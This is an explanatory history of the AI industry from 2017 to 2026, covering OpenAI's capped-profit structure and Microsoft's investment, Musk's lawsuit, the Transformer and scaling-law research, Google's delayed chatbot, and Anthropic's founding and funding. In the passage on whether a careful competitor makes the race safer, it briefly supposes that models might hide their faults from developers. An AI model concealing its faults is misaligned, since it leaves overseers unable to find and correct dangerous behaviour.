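In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors but was controlled by the non-profit's board. The company capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict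 with the non-profit's mission.

Capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment is generous. A year earlier Altman had been discussing a cap of 50 times, and even that would limit returns only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. But the structure solved the immediate problem, because people who would never have donated to a charity could now invest. Altman sent Musk the announcement in advance, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company. OpenAI says it offered him shares more than once and he declined.

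Microsoft was OpenAI's most important investor. It had supported OpenAI since 2016, when it offered $60 million of computing at list price for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI help promote its cloud service. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotional duties. In December 2018 OpenAI, which was founded to compete with Google, was still renting computers from Google, but Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move to Microsoft.

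In July 2019 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Its reasons are documented in an email that Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, sent to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, which later became evidence in court. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over game-playing programs. He changed his mind when the same labs used the computing systems built for that work to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

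His example was BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. Even with the published design, Microsoft needed about six months to train the large version, which had 340 million parameters, because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had BERT at least six months before that, and used its year's lead to put the model into its products and move on to larger ones. Scott attributed a 10-percentage-point jump in Google Search, on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, to models of this kind. He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning, and wrote that this had made him "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal.

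So Microsoft was investing as much to gain experience building big systems as to own a share in a research lab. OpenAI would keep demanding larger clusters, and Microsoft's engineers would have to learn to build them. At the trial Scott said most people at Microsoft had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

### From $1 billion to $122 billion

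Microsoft invested $13 billion in all, most of it around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The later sums in the table come from Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), *OpenAI files for IPO*, and from Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian account of Financial Times reporting.

| Date | Event | Money | Valuation of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | Donations to the non-profit | About $135 million | None |
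| July 2019 | Microsoft's first investment | $1 billion | Not announced |
| By 2023 | Microsoft's total, including the first | $13 billion | About $20 billion in October 2022 |
| October 2025 | Restructuring into OpenAI Group PBC | None raised | Microsoft's stake estimated at $135 billion in 2026 |
| March 2026 | Private funding round | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| September 2026 | New round sought | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion |
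| December 2026 | The same round, reduced | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |

Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026) gives the spring round as $110 billion at a valuation of $840 billion, the figures OpenAI announced in February. The final figures, $122 billion at $852 billion, give the same value of $730 billion before the investment, so OpenAI evidently raised another $12 billion on the same terms. The whole round was about 900 times what the non-profit had raised in donations, and about 12 times what Sutskever had once thought might pay for all the hardware needed to reach AGI.

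The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap on profits. OpenAI's main business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's board and received shares. It now owns about a quarter of the company, according to NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit*. At the March valuation, that stake is worth more than $200 billion on paper.

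The non-profit's board had already tried to use its legal control and failed. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a director, testified that he voted for this because Altman was "not completely candid", then feared the decision would destroy the company. NDTV reports that by the next morning Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to employ Altman and Brockman and buy out the shares of any staff who followed them, at a cost one co-founder put at about $25 billion. Altman was back within five days. OpenAI's directors had a stronger legal position than DeepMind's founders, but the staff could leave and Microsoft could afford to hire them.

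Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in 2026, which let OpenAI make deals with Amazon and with Google, the company its founders had set out to beat.

### Plans to go public

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 8 June 2026, but said it "may be a while" because some things were easier to do as a private company. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect the listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. On 1 December the Financial Times reported that the company was aiming to list in the first half of 2027.

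Raising private money in the meantime has been harder than OpenAI expected. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. The investors have mostly got their way. *Die größten Börsengänge 2027*, a German survey of coming share sales, reports that investors have committed about $11 billion of the $20 billion OpenAI now seeks.

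OpenAI's losses are a large part of the difficulty. Exame reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its most recent quarter, including pay in shares, against $567 million for Anthropic. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and three times that, $105 billion, in 2027.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted both men removed, the restructuring undone, and damages paid to OpenAI's non-profit. Reported damages range from $134 billion in the Los Angeles Times to $150 billion in the Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026).

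The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict. His claims could survive only if the harm occurred after cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in 2019, with Musk's knowledge. In October 2022, after the last cut-off date, he complained to Altman that the rising valuation was a "bait and switch".

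The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, because jurors were to skip that question on the verdict form once they had found the claims late, according to a Chinese legal analysis on Mondaq. Musk promised to appeal, but he first needed a final judgment on this part of the case, which the court had not granted when the analysis appeared. Other claims remain open. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for instance by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals. The judge has expressed doubt about this, citing the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI has countersued for harassment, and in July 2026 the judge appointed a mediator, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. A separate suit over the use of ChatGPT on Apple's iPhones goes to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's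 *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

OpenAI and Musk still disagree about why OpenAI changed its form. OpenAI says that AGI needed billions of dollars a year, that Musk agreed a for-profit company was the way to get them, and that he objected only after failing to gain control of it. Nadella supported this account in court, saying that the non-profit had approved the company in order to pursue its mission. Musk says that he accepted a for-profit arm only "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", and that Altman and Brockman used a charity's money and reputation to build a business and then enriched themselves from it.

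The emails support OpenAI's claim that it needed more money. Sutskever was asking for thousands of GPUs before anyone had negotiated over shares, Musk himself demanded billions a year, and nobody in the correspondence names a donor who would give that much. But the emails do not rule out that the founders also wanted to get rich. In his 2017 diary, which Musk's lawyers showed to the jury, Brockman wrote about "making money for us", and his stake is now worth about $30 billion. In a September 2017 letter to Musk and Altman, he and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that this was why they had not objected sooner to giving Musk control.

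## Google invents the Transformer and OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 2017 to 2023

In June 2019 Kevin Scott told Microsoft's leaders that they were years behind Google. His main example was BERT, a language model based on the Transformer, a method Google had published in 2017. By March 2023 Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, which had used the Transformer to build the best model in the world. Google had only just let the public try a chatbot. A lack of technology cannot be the main reason Google fell behind, because it had invented the Transformer, designed its own chips and trained a larger model than any whose size OpenAI had disclosed.

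### The Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced a type of neural network called the Transformer. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so they could not start on the tenth word until they had finished the ninth. A Transformer processes all the words together. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is, turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and blends in information from the other words in those proportions. In "the river flooded and the bank collapsed", "bank" would draw heavily on "river", so the network would treat it as a riverbank and not a lender. The network repeats this step in each layer, and it learns during training which words should influence which.

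The Transformer can do many of its calculations at the same time, so many chips can share the work. Eight Google researchers built it for translation and trained their best version in three and a half days on eight GPUs. It scored 41.8 for English-to-French translation on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The best earlier system had scored 41.3 and needed about 50 times as much arithmetic to train.

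Google's "Attention Is All You Need" came out in June 2017, just as Ilya Sutskever was telling OpenAI's other founders that progress now depended on spreading single training runs over hundreds of chips. The paper described the Transformer, a language network that was well suited to this and that anyone could use.

### Google's models and OpenAI's

Both companies built on the Transformer in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-1 kept only the half of the design that writes text, a stack of 12 layers (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023), and learned to predict the next word. Google's BERT learned to fill a gap using the words on both sides of it (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which suits a model more to interpreting text than to writing it. BERT set records on 11 language tasks and improved Google's search results, so in 2018 Google's approach looked better.

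| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 117 million | Anyone |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 340 million | Anyone |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | Anyone, from November 2019 |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 billion | Google staff |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Approved developers, then any paying developer from late 2021 |
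| January 2022 | LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | Google staff, later a few testers |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Google staff, then selected developers from March 2023 |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Not published | Anyone, free |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Not published | Subscribers and approved developers |

OpenAI was cautious too at first. It held back the full GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse. Its successor, GPT-3, had 117 times as many parameters and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the request. Researchers who met to discuss GPT-3 found it remarkable that scaling alone had produced such abilities, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). One researcher compared the work to running a particle accelerator, as Sutskever had in 2017.

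Google released BERT publicly but not its conversational models. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, which Google trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Human judges marked each reply on whether it made sense and whether it was specific. For example, "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis" but isn't specific. Meena averaged 79 per cent across the two marks, compared with 86 per cent for people and 56 per cent for the best existing chatbots. The researchers also found that versions of Meena that were better at predicting the next word held better conversations. So by January 2020 Google had evidence that a larger model would probably be a better chatbot. Facebook researchers noted in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) that Google had not released the model or its test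 questions.

LaMDA had about 50 times as many parameters as Meena, and Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues trained it on 1,024 TPUs for about 58 days (*LaMDA*, 2022). They found that size alone made its conversation better but did much less for its safety or for whether reliable sources supported its claims. Further training on human judgements and letting the model look things up helped with both, though it still fell short of people on both.

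*Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) lists PaLM at 540 billion parameters, three times the size of GPT-3. PaLM came out seven months before ChatGPT.

### How to spend a training budget

Two studies, one from each company, shaped how labs spent money on these models. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with anything from a few hundred parameters to 1.5 billion. They fitted two scaling laws to the models' errors in predicting the next token:

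error ∝ parameters^(−0.076)

error ∝ training compute^(−0.050)

The first formula holds when the model has plenty of data and training time, and the second holds when the lab chooses the best model size for its compute budget. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the error by about 5 per cent, and using ten times the compute cuts it by about 11 per cent. The network's shape, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference. A lab with more money could therefore expect a safer return from scaling up than from redesigning the network.

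Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27, so a lab with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Other developers followed, and by 2022 most of the largest models had been trained on roughly that much text.

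DeepMind then showed that growing models faster than their training data wasted compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go to a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much data. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team at OpenAI to that team's use of one training schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs look worse than they were, and to the very small size of many of its models.

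One of their three methods fits the results to a formula in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from too little training text. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. If a lab uses nearly all its compute to make the model larger, the second term shrinks but the third stays large.

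DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its own model Gopher, with the same amount of computation. MMLU, in the last column, is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations (6 × N × D) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
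| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |

Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on the MMLU benchmark with about the same training compute, and it needed much less compute to run because it was smaller. The result made good text as important to labs as chips, because it implied that a model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion or 4.2 trillion tokens, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. That is 12 to 14 times what OpenAI used.

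The evidence at full scale is thin because DeepMind compared only Gopher and Chinchilla, and it had also changed a few other details of the training. One of the three methods gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for its main exponent, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes such a narrow range. The rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter has lasted, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of serving users. Developers now often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheap to run.

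DeepMind had neglected scaling around 2019, but by March 2022 its understanding of the subject was ahead of OpenAI's published work. That month, eight months before ChatGPT's release, its paper "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gave Google and everyone else who read it a method for training better models.

### ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free web page for talking to a successor of GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the model further on people's judgements of its answers. The science was similar to that of Google's LaMDA, but anyone could use ChatGPT.

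The website Metodo Viral repeats the common claim that ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in under two months. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that figure from web traffic, so it is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests, but the growth was undoubtedly extraordinary. Paul Buchheit, who had created Gmail at Google, wrote the day after ChatGPT's launch that Google might be only a year or two from total disruption.

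### Why Google had not released one

At a staff meeting in December 2022, Google employees asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean replied that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and so was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that executives applied the same reasoning to LaMDA.

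The LaMDA researchers had documented the model's weakness on safety and facts ten months before ChatGPT, so Google did not invent this explanation after the fact. Outsiders saw the problem too. When Google let selected authors try its AI writing assistant, it disappointed the novelist Robin Sloan "in a thousand little ways" (Fortune, 2023). Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who knew the technology well, wanted to give the public a demonstration of their chatbot and add it to Google's voice assistant, but executives held it back, according to Digital Trends' *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims*. That article summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

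At the 2023 trial of its lawsuit over Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice argued that Google was far ahead in this kind of AI and kept it from the public to protect search, as Alba and Nylen (2023) reported in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*. Search was valuable enough that Google paid $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. A chatbot's single answer has less room for advertisements than a page of search results and costs more to produce. Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* made the same point about Google's own chatbot. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had left Google and was running a rival chatbot company, said Google's leaders "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams", according to *Google shared AI knowledge with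 the world until ChatGPT caught up*.

The government's best evidence was that Google announced a chatbot 68 days after ChatGPT's release, so Google evidently had the technology ready. But Google would also have moved quickly if it had been holding back to protect its reputation, because releasing a chatbot that made mistakes became less risky once millions of people were already using one. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that releasing the technology earlier would have been "not quite yet responsible" because of errors and offensive answers. Both sides had an interest in their version, since the government needed to show that Google had harmed consumers.

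Google was also slow to sell its models to other companies, more because of caution and a lack of urgency than fear for its search revenue. OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020. Google did not offer PaLM to software developers until March 2023, even though doing so posed much less risk to its advertising. Still, caution and fear for revenue were hard to separate, because wrong answers were especially damaging to a company that made its money from people trusting its answers.

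Between December 2021 and April 2022, DeepMind published the large models Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's other researchers published LaMDA and PaLM. LaMDA alone used about 59,000 chip-days. Google clearly had enough compute for a chatbot, so the division of its chips between two labs cannot be why it did not release one. The division probably helps explain why Google had no equal to GPT-4 in early 2023, because Google had not put all those chips and people into one model.

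Researchers' departures hurt Google less than people often suppose. All eight inventors of the Transformer left, according to a Financial Times article reposted by Today in the Markets. But Sutskever had gone to OpenAI in 2015, before the Transformer existed, and De Freitas and Shazeer left after Google refused to release their chatbot. Google finished LaMDA and trained PaLM without them. Losing these researchers was mostly a result of Google's delay in releasing a chatbot, though it did give Google new competitors.

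Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, said in a December 2025 talk that Google had "messed up" by not taking the Transformer seriously enough and not investing enough in the compute to scale it up (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He said Google was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", and that OpenAI "ran with it" with the help of people from Google such as Sutskever. Brin's account fits most of the record, though it leaves out advertising. It also separates two failures that people often confuse. Google was slow to release a chatbot because it had more to lose than OpenAI, and it was slow to build a better model because it spread its effort too widely.

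### Code red and Bard

In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved teams from other work to build AI products in time for a conference in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reports that Page and Brin, who no longer held executive jobs, met executives to discuss strategy. ITPro's *Internal emails reveal the fear that prompted Microsoft's OpenAI investment* wrongly dates the code red to early 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* described the alarm on 22 December 2022, and Fortune (2025) also places the code red in 2022.

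Google's public tone had been very different a few weeks earlier. In a talk on 5 December, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, stressed the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*).

Pichai announced Google's chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA and was open at first only to a small group of testers, according to Neuron Makers, an online history of AI. The next day Microsoft, by then OpenAI's main investor, unveiled a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Bing had a small share of the search market and little advertising revenue to lose.

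Google's advertisement for Bard included an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. On 8 February Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8 per cent, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion. Some of the fall may have been due to disappointment with an AI presentation that Google gave in Paris the same day. Google's managers had worried about this kind of error. ChatGPT often made similar mistakes, but OpenAI was not publicly traded.

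Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, behind a waiting list. That month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was clearly better than Bard. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety. Google's researchers had published all of these for the Transformer, along with its training time.

### The merger and the first Gemini

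Google's response was still scattered. In March 2023 it offered developers access to PaLM while Bard ran on LaMDA, so two teams were improving different models for different customers. On 20 April Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Hassabis became its chief executive, with authority over most of Google's best AI researchers. Dean became Google's chief scientist, and his first big project was to help build a series of models that could handle images and sound as well as text.

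In May 2023 Google released PaLM 2, which had fewer parameters than PaLM but was better at mathematics and code, much as one would expect from the Chinchilla results.

The new lab announced its model, Gemini, on 6 December 2023. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, lists as authors both Elena Buchatskaya, who had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and Lora Aroyo, who had worked on LaMDA at Google. Google reported that Gemini Ultra, the largest version, scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU, just above the 89.8 per cent of human experts and above the 86.4 per cent that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But Google got that score by letting the model attempt each question up to 32 times and compare its answers. On the usual test, with one attempt per question, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 per cent, behind GPT-4. When GPT-4 also got 32 attempts at each question, it scored 87.3 per cent.

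In December the public got only a smaller version, Gemini Pro, inside Bard. Google began selling access to Ultra in February 2024, almost a year after GPT-4 came out.

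## Anthropic leaves OpenAI and is funded by Google and Amazon, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research who had led the project, resigned before the end of the year, and several colleagues left with him. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. It became OpenAI's strongest competitor with money and chips from Google and Amazon, which both sell their own AI models.

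### The break with OpenAI

OpenAI (2020) announced the departure on 29 December in friendly terms. Amodei's group planned a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", and Sam Altman said he looked forward to working with them. Amodei told staff that both sides wanted safe artificial general intelligence. But OpenAI had started selling access to its models that year, and in the same announcement it put one executive, Mira Murati, in charge of research, products and partnerships. The people leaving apparently wanted more distance between research and products.

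Amodei has since given blunter reasons for leaving. He told Fortune (2023) that a group inside OpenAI had come away from GPT-2 and GPT-3 convinced that models would keep improving with more compute, and that scale alone would not make them safe. By July 2025 he had also said that he ran the GPT-3 project while others at the top decided on governance, safety studies and releases, and that he no longer believed the leadership was sincere, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*. In June 2026 he said there was no point in arguing with people whose vision you do not share and whom you do not trust, according to Business Today (2026). His sister gave a milder account in a conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), saying the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something".

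All of these accounts come from interested parties. In 2020 both sides had reasons to be polite, and by 2025 Amodei was running OpenAI's main competitor. His complaint has some support from outside Anthropic, because Ilya Sutskever gave a similar reason for voting to dismiss Altman in 2023.

### Does a careful competitor make the race safer?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reduces their case to two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. The second is that if those developers compete on safety, their rivals will have to improve too.

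Anthropic argues that its safety researchers need to build the most powerful models themselves because some dangers appear only in those models and cannot be studied without them. *The Checklist*, a plan for the company's safety work, states that this work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology", and lists a shortage of compute and a botched pretraining run among the ways to fail. Amodei gives the example of training models on people's judgements of their answers, a method his team developed at OpenAI to make models easier to control. It did not work on models as small as GPT-1, so the team built GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly to test it.

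That example also supports Anthropic's critics. A safety project produced the models that led to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT set off Google's "code red". The critics expect any strong new lab to have the same effect, because it attracts investors and customers, and its rivals respond by spending more and releasing sooner. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) attributed that summer's upheaval at Google's lab to pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold, has since joined Anthropic. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can also use the reasoning of Anthropic's founders. Altman used it against Google in 2015, and Anthropic's founders then used it against OpenAI.

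How much the extra speed matters depends on how hard AI is to control. If developers can spot dangerous behaviour and correct it as they go, an additional careful lab is probably a gain. If models can hide their faults, or if learning to control them takes decades of research, the lost time may outweigh the benefits of the lab's research. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, rates Anthropic's effect as clearly positive in its optimistic scenarios and negative in its pessimistic ones.

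Anthropic replies partly by pointing to its own conduct. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and other public models was smaller. The delay was a real sacrifice, since ChatGPT won users that Claude might have had. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to add safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Amodei says this gave people at other companies "permission" to argue for similar rules, in what he calls a race to the top. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Rivals did copy the document, then, but it is much harder to tell whether they became more careful as a result.

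Commercial success has made restraint more expensive for Anthropic. Amodei admitted in February 2026 that the company struggles to balance safety with profits, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. Anthropic has sometimes accepted the cost, as when it clashed with the Pentagon that year over military use of its models. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also found that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this plan fails. A few weeks later, just after the company listed its shares, Amodei promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after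 record IPO*. In September, he had called on the whole industry to slow down. To keep his promise, Anthropic would probably have to slow down alone at times.

The critics seem right that Anthropic has sped up the race. Nobody has measured whether its safety research and the example it has set have made up for that.

### Who paid for it

| Date | Main investors | Sum | Valuation of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
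| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn and others | $124 million | Not announced |
| April 2022 | FTX ($500 million) and others | $580 million | Not announced |
| September 2023 to November 2024 | Amazon | $8 billion, in stages | Not announced |
| October 2023 | Google | $500 million, with up to $1.5 billion to follow | Not announced |
| September 2025 | ICONIQ and others | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| November 2025 | Nvidia and Microsoft | Up to $10 billion and up to $5 billion | About $350 billion |
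| February 2026 | GIC and others | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow | $350 billion |
| April 2026 | Google | $10 billion, with up to $30 billion to follow | $350 billion |
| May 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and others | Includes $15 billion from cloud companies | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Stock-market investors | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

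Tallinn had also been an early investor in DeepMind. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of stealing its customers' money. In 2024 the bankrupt exchange's administrators sold its stake in Anthropic, about 8 per cent, for about $1.3 billion to help repay those customers. One per cent of Anthropic was worth about $15 billion at the price of the November 2026 share sale.

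Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports a valuation of $350 billion for the Google deal, while The Decoder reports $380 billion. The lower figure excludes the $30 billion that Anthropic had raised in February. Google got a good price either way, because other investors valued the company at $965 billion a month later.

Google's first $10 billion was in cash. The other $30 billion depends on performance targets. Anthropic's contracts show that these are revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon's later payments depend on how much computing capacity is in place. Anthropic blacked out the exact targets in the public copies of both agreements.

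### Why Google supplies a rival

Google's investment brings it a very large customer. Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion with Google, at least $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the next seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Its commitment to Google is nearly three times the most Google has promised to invest in it.

Anthropic also creates demand for TPUs. Designing a chip costs about the same however many Google makes, so a large outside buyer spreads that cost over more chips. It also shows other buyers that they can train frontier models without Nvidia. In October 2025 the two companies were discussing a TPU deal worth high tens of billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* (2025). By May 2026 Anthropic had signed up for five gigawatts of next-generation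 TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, a chip company that helps make TPUs, according to GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund that invests in Anthropic. The first of that capacity should start running in 2027.

Google gains even if Claude beats Gemini, because it owns part of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put Google's stake after the listing at 13.7 per cent and reported that each dollar of Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.8 billion to Google. At the offer price of $83, Google's stake was worth nearly $150 billion, and Amazon's 14.7 per cent was worth a little more. Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

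When Google sells Anthropic the use of its TPUs, it has fewer left to train Gemini. But refusing to sell would probably not have held Anthropic back for long, because Anthropic also buys computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Google would have lost the sale and the shares in Anthropic, and Amazon would have gained a bigger customer.

Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and lets it pay the rent with notes, in effect IOUs, of up to $42 billion in total. Rijo found that the notes carry 9 per cent interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting. If left unpaid for five years, $1 billion in notes would grow to about $1.56 billion.

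Critics call such deals circular, because an investor's money can come back to it as sales. So far, less money has come back this way than the deals suggest. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October 2026, so customers had paid most of its bills. The danger is in Anthropic's spending commitments, which Daily Sabah puts at more than $500 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up the named contracts to $637 billion, and Mowshowitz reaches roughly $800 billion. Even the lowest figure is about seven years of revenue at the rate of autumn 2026. If Anthropic's sales fell, Google and Amazon would lose money on their shares and business from Anthropic at the same time.

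Competition authorities looked at these partnerships and let them stand. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided it had no power to investigate Amazon's partnership because Anthropic's British sales were too small. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. The commission took no action against Anthropic's investors.

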